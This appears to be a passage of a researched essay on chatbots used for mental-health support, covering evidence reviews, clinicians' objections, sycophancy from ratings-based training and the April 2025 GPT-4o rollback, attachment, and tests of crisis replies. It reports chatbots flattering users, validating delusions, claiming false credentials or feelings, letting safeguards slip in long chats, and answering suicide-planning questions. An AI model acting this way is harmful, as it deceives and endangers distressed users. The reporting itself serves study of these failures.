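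The 16% is therefore a share of studies, not of products or users. If ten teams each tested whether ChatGPT could recognise depression in a paragraph of text, and two others ran trials of it with patients, the figure would be 17% even though all twelve had studied the same product. Products that nobody has studied do not count. The review ends in 2024, before Heinz and colleagues published the Therabot trial and Kuta and colleagues published their own trial.

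The same preprint includes a different 16% figure, from a review of 132 studies by Gaus and colleagues. This is the share of studies involving clients in which researchers screened the chatbot's output for potentially harmful replies.

Other counts also show that researchers have seldom tested outcomes. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, a review of 55 papers on language models in mental health care, found that only four assessed an effect on treatment or its outcomes, and only two of those included diagnosed patients. An untested product may still be useful, and new technologies usually go through feasibility studies first. But hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT before researchers had done much outcome testing, whereas a new drug has to pass trials before it goes on sale.

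### Feeling helped and getting better

High satisfaction ratings, like those in RAND's survey, are weak evidence of recovery, since they may partly reflect chatbots' flattery of users. Any benefits may also fade. BN and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which chatbots had no substantial effect on depression or anxiety at a three-month follow-up.

Supporters can answer that relief is worth having even if it doesn't last. People phone friends for comfort without needing a randomised trial to show that it helps, and getting through a panic attack at night is valuable even though a questionnaire three months later won't detect it. This is a reasonable argument for using the chatbot for company or comfort, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the chatbot treats depression. The evidence for that claim is a modest result from a single small trial.

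### Filling a gap or delaying care

A chatbot could also keep people from care they would otherwise have sought, and some of the recent users in Gallup's survey said this had happened to them. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 28% of participants had turned to AI partly because they didn't think their problem was serious enough for professional help. Some of them were probably right, but if others were wrong, a soothing conversation could delay their treatment by months. Such a delay matters much more in early psychosis or anorexia than in short-lived stress from work.

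Supporters of this view reply that a chatbot can't delay care that people have no way to get, and that it may lead them to treatment. In KFF's poll, many people who had used AI for mental health later followed up with a professional, though some would have done so anyway.

The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues only partly supports the idea that chatbots lead people to care. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support to nearly nine in ten participants, but those who got this suggestion more often were no more likely to have contacted a professional. Suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer were associated with contacting someone they trusted. The survey can't show that these suggestions caused the contact, but the pattern fits what participants said had held them back, which was more often worry about other people than a lack of services.

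### Small gains for many, grave harm to a few

Even if most users benefit, the total effect could be bad. Suppose that a million people talk to a chatbot about low mood for a year, and that 300,000 of them each gain the equivalent of one extra good week. Suppose also that the chatbot causes some deaths, each costing about 2,000 weeks of life, or 38 years. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Deaths caused | Good weeks gained | Weeks of life lost | Net effect |
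|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300,000 | 100,000 | +200,000 |
| 150 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 0 |
| 300 | 300,000 | 600,000 | −300,000 |

The answer changes from good to bad at 150 deaths, or about one user in 6,700. A trial the size of the one by Luettgau and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these cases, because it would be expected to include fewer than one such death even in the worst of them. The 75% satisfaction rate can't distinguish between them either, because satisfaction could be equally high in all three.

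Supporters of access can fairly object that the table leaves out deaths the chatbot prevents. If it prevented 200 in the last case, the net loss would be 100 lives, and the total would be positive again. There is some reason to think chatbots do prevent deaths. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 61% of the participants who considered it very important that AI help them stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges said it did so often or almost every time. But these are self-reports, and the survey could not include anyone who had died.

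Another objection is that no number of slightly better weeks makes up for a death. Anyone who holds this view will reject weighing total benefits against total harms, whatever the result. But the benefits and harms may be partly separable. DB Recovery Resources' *Warning* summarises the psychiatrist Allen Frances's argument that chatbots are useful for the majority of users with milder disorders and dangerous for those with more severe ones. Similarly, Varadarajan and colleagues found that participants with and without suicidal ideation in the past year reported about the same benefits, but those with it reported more dependence and more harmful replies. Of the 21 participants who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year, 19 reported that a chatbot had normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an unfounded belief, compared with 54% of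 the whole sample.

If so, a company could keep most of the benefit by treating high-risk users differently, for example by passing them to a human. This may be hard in practice because the people at highest risk want it least. When participants ranked possible replies to a message about suicide, those without recent suicidal ideation clearly preferred crisis resources or a handover to a person over continuing the conversation. Those with two or more signs of high risk had almost no preference.

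## The view that a general-purpose chatbot should not do a clinician's work

Professional bodies accept that a general-purpose chatbot can comfort people, but they argue that it can't do the rest of a clinician's work. The American Psychological Association advises the public not to rely on chatbots for psychotherapy or psychological treatment, though it says they may be a suitable supplement for someone who already has a therapist. The Jed Foundation welcomed this advice in *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, citing safety risks that independent testers had found.

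The association had taken a similar position in a December 2024 letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. It complained that the makers of these chatbots did not have to show that they were safe or effective (Harris, 2025). But it wrote that the technology could widen access to care if companies used it responsibly alongside licensed professionals. Psychologists have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but patients far outnumber providers, so probably few psychologists are short of work.

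### What treatment involves besides support

Treatment starts with working out what is wrong. Someone who has slept badly for a week and has racing thoughts may be worried about exams, depressed or entering a manic episode. Therapists often encourage depressed patients to take on more activities, but the same advice could make mania worse. The American Psychological Association says there is no consensus that chatbots have the abilities this work requires, which include assessing risk, reading non-verbal cues and recognising the limits of their own knowledge.

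A therapist also has to say unwelcome things. The association describes a strong, trusting relationship between patient and therapist as one of the most reliable predictors of successful treatment. Trust makes it easier for a patient to hear that they are avoiding something, or that their account of a quarrel is inconsistent. The association worries that users may feel this trust towards a chatbot that mostly agrees with them.

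Treatment also takes time. A therapist who set a goal in the first week can notice in the sixth that the patient keeps finding reasons to put it off. A chatbot with a memory could do some of this, but the association wants developers to limit that memory. This is consistent with its wish for continuity in treatment only because it thinks chatbots should not provide treatment at all.

Finally, whoever does a clinician's work must be accountable for the result. Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues point out in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025) that an American therapist who treats a patient remotely needs a licence valid in both their own state and the patient's, and can lose it for misconduct. They also describe a Character.AI persona called "Therapist" that falsely claimed to be a licensed counsellor, while a small disclaimer at the bottom of the page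 told users to treat everything it said as fiction. The persona had taken part in more than 40 million conversations.

### How reassurance can make anxiety worse

In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), unwanted thoughts cause intense anxiety, and the person repeats some action to relieve it. The action can be washing or checking, but it can also be asking for reassurance. The American Psychological Association warns that chatbots may reinforce reassurance-seeking, worry and rumination in people with OCD or anxiety. It doesn't explain how, but the argument is familiar from the treatment of OCD. Suppose a woman is afraid that she has caught a fatal disease from a door handle:

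1. She asks ChatGPT whether this is possible.
2. ChatGPT correctly tells her that it is extremely unlikely, and she feels better within seconds.
3. The relief rewards her for asking, so she is more likely to ask the next time she is afraid.
4. "Extremely unlikely" is not certainty. She remembers a cut on her finger, the fear returns, and she asks again with the new detail.
5. Because she asks every time, she never learns that the fear would have faded by itself, or that she can live with a small doubt.

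Therapists treat OCD by breaking this cycle with exposure and response prevention, in which the patient faces the feared situation without performing the ritual. Iftikhar and colleagues give the example of a therapist who prevents a patient with compulsive hand-washing from washing. Similarly, the woman with the door handle would touch it and then not ask anyone about it.

A husband whose wife asks him the same question ten times in an evening will probably notice, and may refuse to answer. ChatGPT will usually answer the tenth time as readily as the first, and if she opens a new chat, it may not have access to the earlier nine questions. Each answer could be accurate and kind while the ten together make her worse. A scripted test that grades single replies would miss this harm.

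The same reasoning applies to avoidance. A man with social anxiety who has a chatbot write every difficult message never finds out that he could have managed without it. However, the association suggests that a patient might practise introductions with a chatbot, provided that they go on to practise with people.

This is a good argument, but it is based on how anxiety works, not on studies of chatbots. The association cites no trial showing that people with OCD get worse when they use one. The argument also applies to a minority of users. Most people who ask once whether a mole looks normal or a friend is angry with them will accept the answer and move on.

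### The Brown University study

Iftikhar and colleagues, most of them computer scientists at Brown University, examined what happens when people tell a chatbot to act as a therapist. Between 18 May 2023 and 12 October 2024, they followed seven peer counsellors from an online support platform who had training in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. The counsellors wrote instructions for three OpenAI models (GPT-3.0, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), two from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet) and two from Meta (Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2). They tested the instructions on themselves in 110 sessions and revised them as they went. The researchers studied 60 group discussions in which the counsellors talked about these sessions.

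Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions. These were built from public transcripts of real sessions between clients and human peer counsellors, with a model writing the counsellor's replies. The researchers drew up a list of 15 ethical risks under five themes from the comments of all ten practitioners.

| Theme | Risks |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the client's circumstances | Applying one method rigidly; dismissing the client's experience |
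| Poor collaboration | Lecturing; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; wrongly suggesting that clients cause their own problems |
| Deceptive empathy | Claiming to understand or to feel; posing as a companion |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Poor safety and crisis management | Putting clients who can't spot its mistakes at a disadvantage; mishandling crises; failing to recognise the limits of its competence; abandoning the client |

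In one simulated session, the client said she felt that her father wished she had never been born. The chatbot called this a significant pain and a heavy burden. All three psychologists thought the reply made things worse, because it supported her belief when a CBT therapist would have helped her examine it. A therapist could reasonably start with sympathy, so the objection is mainly that the chatbot never went on to help her examine the belief.

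One psychologist calls it "deceptive empathy" when a chatbot uses phrases such as "I understand" or "I hear you". In one session, the chatbot used "dear friend" to address a client whose mother had died. Iftikhar and colleagues consider any such phrase deceptive because it refers to a self, which the model does not have. They worry that clients will come to depend on the chatbot as a companion they think cares about them.

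The category is hard to apply. After a chatbot gave a distressed client a brief refusal and a suggestion to talk to a professional, one psychologist said it should have provided a crisis line number "with empathy and compassion". Peer counsellors also complained that replies about suicidal thoughts felt cold. A chatbot can say very little that sounds compassionate without using words that imply feeling. It also isn't clear that a user who knows the chatbot is a program has been deceived, although ELIZA's users became attached to it despite knowing this.

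The risk to clients who can't spot mistakes seems more important. One peer counsellor said the model still made quite a few errors, but they knew enough to redirect it. Someone who has never had therapy may mistake a lecture or a wrong interpretation for good treatment. The counsellors' experience also weakens the suggestion that users should just write better instructions, since they spent 18 months doing so and the problems persisted.

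Brown University's *New study* (2025) announced that chatbots "systematically violate" ethical standards. The problems recurred across models, but the paper doesn't report how often each one occurred or how human counsellors would have done against the same list. Some of the risks, such as the gender bias, seem to rest on very few observations. The simulated sessions reused clients' words from conversations with a human, so the clients could not object to a bad reply or steer the chatbot away from it. All the models are more than two years old. The study is good evidence of the ways a chatbot can fail as a therapist, but it doesn't measure how often current ones do.

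### What the wider research has found

Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, collected 119 papers on how chatbots might damage mental health. They identified 22 types of harm and sorted them into five groups:

- psychiatric and psychological harm, such as worsening suicidal ideation or delusions
- harm to behaviour and relationships, such as emotional dependence
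- harm to thinking and learning, such as relying on a chatbot for work one should practise
- unsafe output, such as false information and sycophancy
- problems of privacy and regulation, such as the loss of sensitive data

The count of 22 harms is less alarming than it sounds, because all of them come from the 32 papers that contain only argument and commentary, with no new data. Data security was the most common concern, raised in 13 of those papers, while false information and bias each appeared in 12. Several other harms appeared in just one paper, including the claim that having too many chatbots to choose from will overwhelm people.

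A further 29 papers tested chatbots for mental health support, but only two observed patients talking to a chatbot, and 18 were scripted tests or similar. Diel and colleagues point out that such tests don't measure harm, because real users may write differently from invented ones and may ignore a bad answer. The tests may also overrate the chatbots, because they usually start a new chat, while real users have long histories and replies get worse as a conversation goes on.

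Diel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how often most of these harms occur or how badly they affect users. A few experiments have shown that people who hand mental work such as essay writing to a chatbot then perform worse at it themselves. This is the best-supported harm in the review, but it has little to do with therapy.

The reviewers also left out papers that focused on benefits, did not assess the quality of the papers they included, and finished searching in November 2025. They warn readers not to conclude from the review that chatbots are mostly harmful. The review supports the clinicians' call for caution, particularly with severe illness, but it doesn't show that the average user would be better off without a chatbot.

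### Why a chat is less private than a therapy session

Therapists have a duty of confidentiality, and patients also have legal privilege, which in most cases lets them keep what they said in therapy out of court. Conversations with ChatGPT have no equivalent privilege, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned on a podcast in July 2025 (Kumar, 2025, *'Not covered under legal privilege'*). Altman said that if a user discussed their most sensitive problems with ChatGPT and a lawsuit followed, "we could be required to produce that". Quartz quotes him as saying that conversations with AI should have the same privacy as conversations with a therapist.

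A court has since considered a similar question about lawyers. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a criminal defendant's exchanges with the chatbot Claude from inspection by the government. According to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era*, the judge gave three reasons: Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on chats and disclose them to third parties, and the defendant had used Claude without direction from his lawyer. One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and this one was not about therapy. But Claude is not a therapist either, and the same privacy policy covers conversations about personal matters such as a divorce.

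Diel and colleagues note that HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, does not automatically apply to chatbots, even those marketed for health. A new legal privilege would keep chats out of court but would not stop companies from using them for training or advertising.

Some users would still choose the chatbot for privacy. A therapist may have to act on what a patient says, which worried the participant in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues who feared being admitted to hospital. For such a person, the risk of telling a professional is immediate, while the risk that a court will demand the chat may seem remote. They may be right about their own situation, but they can only judge it if they know that the chat is on record.

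### Replies to the clinicians

One reply is that human therapists also make mistakes. They misdiagnose people, flatter them and sometimes keep them in treatment that isn't working. Zainab Iftikhar, quoted by IFLScience, answers that boards can discipline therapists and patients can hold them liable, while no established system does this for chatbots. This is true, but it doesn't show whether therapists or chatbots make more mistakes. Accountability mainly helps after a mistake, by compensating the patient and stopping the therapist from harming the next one. Without it, a faulty chatbot can repeat the same error with millions of people, although its maker can also correct the error for all of them at once.

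Society doesn't require a licence for every kind of emotional support. The real clients in the Brown study's transcripts were talking to peer counsellors, who had some training but were not licensed clinicians. If that is acceptable, the objection to chatbots has to be that they do the job worse, or that they take on cases a peer counsellor would refer to someone else, not simply that they are unlicensed.

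Another reply is that professional codes were written for human practitioners. Some of their rules work well for software because they protect the client in either case. For example, a client in crisis needs a route to urgent help whether they are talking to a psychologist or to Claude. But therapists also build trust by mentioning their own experiences, such as a sleepless night, and a chatbot can't do this honestly. Iftikhar and colleagues partly concede the point by calling for new standards for chatbots, and PsyPost adds that these would have to cover problems specific to AI, such as users' dependence on it.

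Many users could also say they never wanted treatment. Someone who wants to complain about their boss for ten minutes doesn't need an assessment, and holding ChatGPT to a psychologist's standards would be like holding a friend to them. This is the best of the replies, and it is compatible with the clinicians' position. But the models in the Brown study were not good sounding boards either, since one counsellor complained that they kept offering advice when none was needed. What users want is also an unreliable guide to what they need. For example, the woman with the door handle wants a quick answer to a factual question, but getting it keeps her ill.

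The clinicians' advice is least useful to people who have no therapist. The American Psychological Association approves of chatbots as a supplement to therapy, which excludes the people whom supporters of access most want to help. It argues that governments should fund human care, and that promoting unregulated chatbots instead would be "an abdication of our responsibility". That may be the right policy, but training more therapists will take years. The association leaves it to future research to determine whether AI could safely support patients on long waiting lists in the meantime.

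## The view that the harm comes from how the products are designed

Critics of the industry think people could confide in a machine fairly safely, and that most of the danger comes from products that agree too readily, flatter users, claim to have feelings and prolong conversations. The clinicians' objection, by contrast, applies to any general-purpose chatbot, however well designed.

Many of those who hold this view study how chatbots behave. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford University who has analysed transcripts of delusional conversations, attributes the trouble more to badly calibrated social behaviour than to "the evil AI". In Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), he describes systems that defer to the user and extend the conversation, with no way of slowing it down when it goes wrong. Myra Cheng and her colleagues, also mostly at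 Stanford, say companies have little incentive to make their chatbots less flattering because users prefer flattery. This view is more hopeful than the clinicians' because a company can change a design.

### How training on ratings rewards agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company adjusts a model after its initial training:

1. OpenAI gives the model a message and has it write replies.
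2. It scores the replies with "reward signals", which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.
3. It adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

If a model is trained partly on users' ratings, and users rate agreement slightly higher than disagreement, each round of training makes the model slightly more agreeable, whether or not the user is right. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Another training signal that rewards accuracy can limit the tendency, but only if it has enough weight in the total score.

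People seem to rate agreement more highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to endorse what they had done or not to. Those who got the endorsement were about 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The paper's 2025 preprint reports a 9% difference in rated quality. That is small for a single reply, but training applies the preference repeatedly.

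Ordinary models already agree with users a lot. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 of them, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had decided that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. This comparison exaggerates the gap between models and people, because choosing posts this way fixes the human figure at 0%. Any second judge would disagree with some of the forum's verdicts, though a careful one would probably not disagree with half of them.

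### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a well-documented example of this process. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

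The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response and launched it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The update reached some users on Thursday 24 April and the rest on Friday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, and even supporting delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives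 with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI said in its first explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its second, on 2 May, it promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, test for sycophancy before release and announce even subtle changes.

The episode shows that a company can accidentally make its chatbot much more flattering while most of its tests look fine. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its account an early assessment. The update also can't explain everything people blame on sycophancy. The New York Times reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails came at least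 three weeks before the update, so either earlier versions were already too flattering or flattery was not the only cause.

### Why long conversations go wrong

A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. If it accepted the user's account at the start, its later replies tend to be consistent with that acceptance. The user also keeps adding details from their own side, so after an hour the conversation consists almost entirely of one person's story and the model's agreement with it.

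Anthropic uses this effect to make its tests harder. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), it had newer Claude models continue real conversations in which older ones had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. Anthropic compares this to steering a ship that is already moving. Claude Opus 4.7 did better on this test than its predecessor.

The same researchers used software to examine about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what they should do. It detected sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back against Claude (18%) as when they did not (9%). Pushback may make Claude more sycophantic, but users may also push back more in heated cases, where a balanced answer is already harder to give.

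Safeguards can also become less reliable in long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI said that parts of the model's safety training may "degrade" as a conversation grows, but didn't explain why. A likely reason is that a long conversation sets its own pattern, which competes with the one the model learned in training.

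### How a worry can become a belief

Here is an invented example. Leila works in an office, and her manager has just held a meeting without her.

1. Leila tells a chatbot about the meeting and says that she feels sick about it. An agreeable chatbot replies that exclusion hurts and that she should trust her instincts. A better one is just as sympathetic, but asks what the meeting was about and whether she would normally have gone.
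2. She adds that two colleagues stopped talking when she walked into the kitchen. The agreeable chatbot calls this a pattern. The better one replies that they may have been discussing her or something else entirely, and that she can't tell which from their silence.
3. She asks for the signs that a company is trying to push someone out. The agreeable chatbot lists ten, vague enough that she recognises six. The better one gives her some signs, since companies do sometimes push people out, but also describes what would count against the idea. It suggests that she ask her manager about the meeting.
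4. She mentions that her sister thinks she is reading too much into it. The agreeable chatbot replies that her sister hasn't seen what she has seen. The better one points out that her sister knows her well, and asks what her reasons were.
5. At three in the morning, Leila writes that she has barely slept for a week, that she now knows the whole team is plotting against her, and that she wants help with an email accusing them. The agreeable chatbot praises her courage and writes the email. The better one doesn't accept that there is a plot. It suggests that she send nothing tonight, call her sister, and see a doctor soon about the sleeplessness and fear.

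The damage builds up because the chatbot bases each agreeable reply on its earlier ones as if they were established, and in the fourth it dismisses the person best placed to disagree. The better chatbot never tells Leila that she is wrong, since it has no way of knowing whether she is.

In August 2025, OpenAI gave a similar example of a user who feels invincible after two nights without sleep and believes they can drive around the clock. OpenAI said that ChatGPT might respond with curiosity and so subtly reinforce the belief. The company said it was working on an update that would make ChatGPT explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest.

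### How persona, memory and voice could create attachment

People respond to social cues even when they know that a program produces them, as ELIZA's users did. A chatbot that jokes, expresses affection and mentions feelings of its own gives many such cues. A chatbot that remembers past conversations may also be easier to go back to than a person who needs everything explained. A realistic voice may make it easier to forget that the speaker is a program. The New York Times reported that in 2024, outside testers of ChatGPT's new voice, which sighed and paused for breath, told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended.

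The evidence is much better for persona than for memory or voice. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of Meta's model Llama-3.1-70B to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions, and participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. People with the warmer versions scored about 6 points higher out of 100 on sadness when conversations ended, and about 14 points higher on seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool. Moderate warmth had the largest effect, while the warmest version put some people off.

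Giving the model a memory of earlier chats made little difference, perhaps because the warmer versions seemed to know people personally even without it. In the month-long study that OpenAI ran with MIT, voice made no difference either.

Users at first rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session, while their sadness at parting grew. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people go on wanting something they enjoy less. The comparison is a little strong, because the warmer versions neither improved nor worsened users' emotional and social health, and most of the growth in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access.

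Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, offer a broader framework. They link each trait back to possible causes, such as commercial incentives, and forward to possible harms, such as weaker human relationships. They examine four traits in detail:

- the relationship has no natural end
- the company may withdraw the product
- the chatbot seems anxious about the relationship
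- the user feels a need to protect the chatbot

Some Replika users, for example, have felt guilty about deleting their companion. The framework also covers ChatGPT when people use it for company, because Knox and colleagues include any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its maker intended. But they present the causal links as hypotheses. They also drew partly on science fiction to identify the traits.

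Their definition of harm is more useful. They compare the user's situation with two alternatives: having no chatbot and having a more responsibly designed one. A lonely man might be happier with his chatbot than he was without it, even though it discourages him from seeing his one remaining friend. The chatbot has helped him compared with having none, but it has harmed him if a better one would have cheered him up without discouraging him from seeing his friend. Supporters of access mostly make the first comparison and critics of design the second, so they can agree on what happened to him and still disagree about whether the product is harmful.

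### What users say about sycophancy

Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They identified five concerns: that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, distorts the user's account of events, blames users for its own mistakes, is addictive, and provides psychological support without supervision.

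In a story close to Leila's, a user in conflict with a colleague said ChatGPT had called their feelings completely justified and praised their bravery in raising the issue. The user later decided they had been reading too much into things. Another person described a partner who constantly sought reassurance from ChatGPT, even about whether he was making good food choices. When his therapist told him to stop, he became angry and talked about cancelling his next appointment.

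About 2.6% of the discussion was about delusions and 1.4% about addiction. These are not rates of harm, because Noshin and Sultana found the posts by searching for 73 terms related to sycophancy and estimated the shares with lists of words, and many of the stories are second-hand. Users can also be wrong about the product. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a companion study by Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), quotes a user who thought that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was objective and that ChatGPT became too agreeable only after May. OpenAI's account is nearly the reverse. The complaint that chatbots blame users also doesn't fit the theory of sycophancy, since a chatbot that blames users is agreeing with them too little.

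### Whether warmth is part of what helps

Removing the affirmation altogether could hurt some of the people critics want to protect. Noshin and colleagues found that users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often seek and value affirming replies. One user in the same forum had called ChatGPT "mom" while recovering from a painful childhood, and was distressed when an update took away the compliments.

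Ideally, a company would keep a chatbot's warmth and remove its tendency to agree with users, but the research seems to conflict on whether it can. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a friendly tone did not change how much a reply swayed people, and only the endorsement mattered. But Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that training for warmth made models agree more with false beliefs. According to their 2025 preprint, they trained five models, including GPT-4o, to write more warmly, and the warm versions made errors 11 percentage points more often than the originals when users stated a false belief. Two models they trained to be colder did about as well as the originals, or better.

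These results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues changed a reply's tone but not its verdict, while Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher changed the model, and its verdicts changed along with its tone. A reply can therefore be both kind and honest, but a company that trains a model only for kindness will probably make it somewhat less honest.

The benefits of sycophancy look short-lived. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, most of whom had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o (from November 2024). People felt better and more understood after each conversation with the sycophantic version, but their well-being over the three weeks was no better. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the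 neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The trial can't show whether sycophancy lowered satisfaction or the neutral chatbot raised it, because the group without a chatbot did not complete the weekly surveys.

Users may still resist a change. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of 500 people preferred the sycophantic version after trying all three. OpenAI once restored GPT-4o after paying users asked for it. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues is more encouraging, because people gradually came to like the colder versions. But those people were not giving up a warmer chatbot they were already attached to.

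### Whether companies design for time spent

Some critics accuse companies of deliberately keeping people talking. OpenAI denies this, saying that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention" and that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks. Its account of the April 2025 update says that it looks at usage patterns, as well as ratings, when it tries a new version on a small number of users. This doesn't contradict the denial, since a company can track usage to find faults without trying to maximise it, but a version that people use more could look better in testing.

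The New York Times reported that OpenAI's safety researchers had suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. OpenAI didn't adopt the idea for months, and according to three employees, some people at the company thought the study behind it was too small and not rigorous enough. ChatGPT had break reminders by August 2025. The delay suggests that user welfare was a low priority, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI planned to get people hooked.

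The financial incentive is also less simple than critics suggest. A subscriber pays the same fee for ten messages as for a thousand, and the company pays for the computing power each message uses. The company therefore benefits from renewals rather than from longer conversations. But people renew products they like, so flattery could increase revenue even if nobody tried to lengthen conversations. A company that earned its money from advertising would have more reason to prolong them. The criticism applies better to some companion products. Knox and colleagues note that the developers of XiaoIce explicitly optimised it for engagement.

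### How to separate design from vulnerability

To find out whether design or vulnerability causes the harm, researchers would have to vary the design for similar users and see whether the harm changes. Suppose they gave a neutral or a sycophantic chatbot to people with and without a history of psychosis. The table shows how many in every 10,000 might develop delusions within a year under three explanations. (All these numbers are invented.)

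| Explanation | History, neutral | History, sycophantic | No history, neutral | No history, sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only vulnerability matters | 40 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Only design matters | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Design matters mostly for vulnerable people | 40 | 120 | 2 | 3 |

In the last row, nearly everyone harmed is vulnerable, but a better design would prevent most of the cases. Evidence that the victims were already ill therefore doesn't rule out the product's design as a cause of the harm.

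For milder harms, the evidence favours design as the explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of sycophancy were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy made people less willing to patch up a quarrel, even after adjusting for personality and demographics. But these trials are far too small to detect effects on delusions or suicide, and it would be unethical to assign people with a history of psychosis to a sycophantic chatbot.

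Companies could use the conversation records they already have to test whether design matters. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its model for a few days and then reversed the change, while its users stayed largely the same. If signs of delusion in their conversations rose after the change and fell after the reversal, that would be good evidence that design matters. Comparing users with and without earlier signs of illness would show which users it affects. A few days may be too short for new delusions to form, but might be long enough for existing ones to get worse.

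## How chatbots answer people who are suicidal, delusional or in distress

In tests, the newest chatbots almost never encourage suicide. The best of them also rarely go along with a user's delusion, though several leading models from 2024 and 2025 did so in most conversations. The newest chatbots do less well when a user only hints at danger, when a conversation is long, and when the reply should tell the person where to get help. Nearly all of this evidence comes from scripted tests. In many of the recent tests, one language model plays the user and another grades the replies.

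### The tests of 2025

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025) reports one of the best-known early tests, from Stanford University. Jared Moore and colleagues described people with various conditions to GPT-4o and several of Meta's Llama models, then asked questions such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with them. The answers showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. The researchers also sent chatbots messages that should worry a therapist. In one, the user mentioned losing a job and then asked a factual question whose answer could help someone plan a suicide. Some chatbots simply answered it. Newer models have replaced these, but later tests have kept finding problems with how chatbots handle messages whose parts seem harmless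 separately but are worrying together.

In a RAND study published in August 2025, clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by how risky it would be to answer them, and researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, the chatbots' responses matched the clinicians' ratings for the safest and the most dangerous questions. Responses varied widely for the questions in between, and from one chatbot to another. The middle range probably includes much of what people in distress ask, such as how to cope with suicidal thoughts. When ChatGPT declined to answer, it consistently gave an outdated hotline number instead of 988, the current US crisis line.

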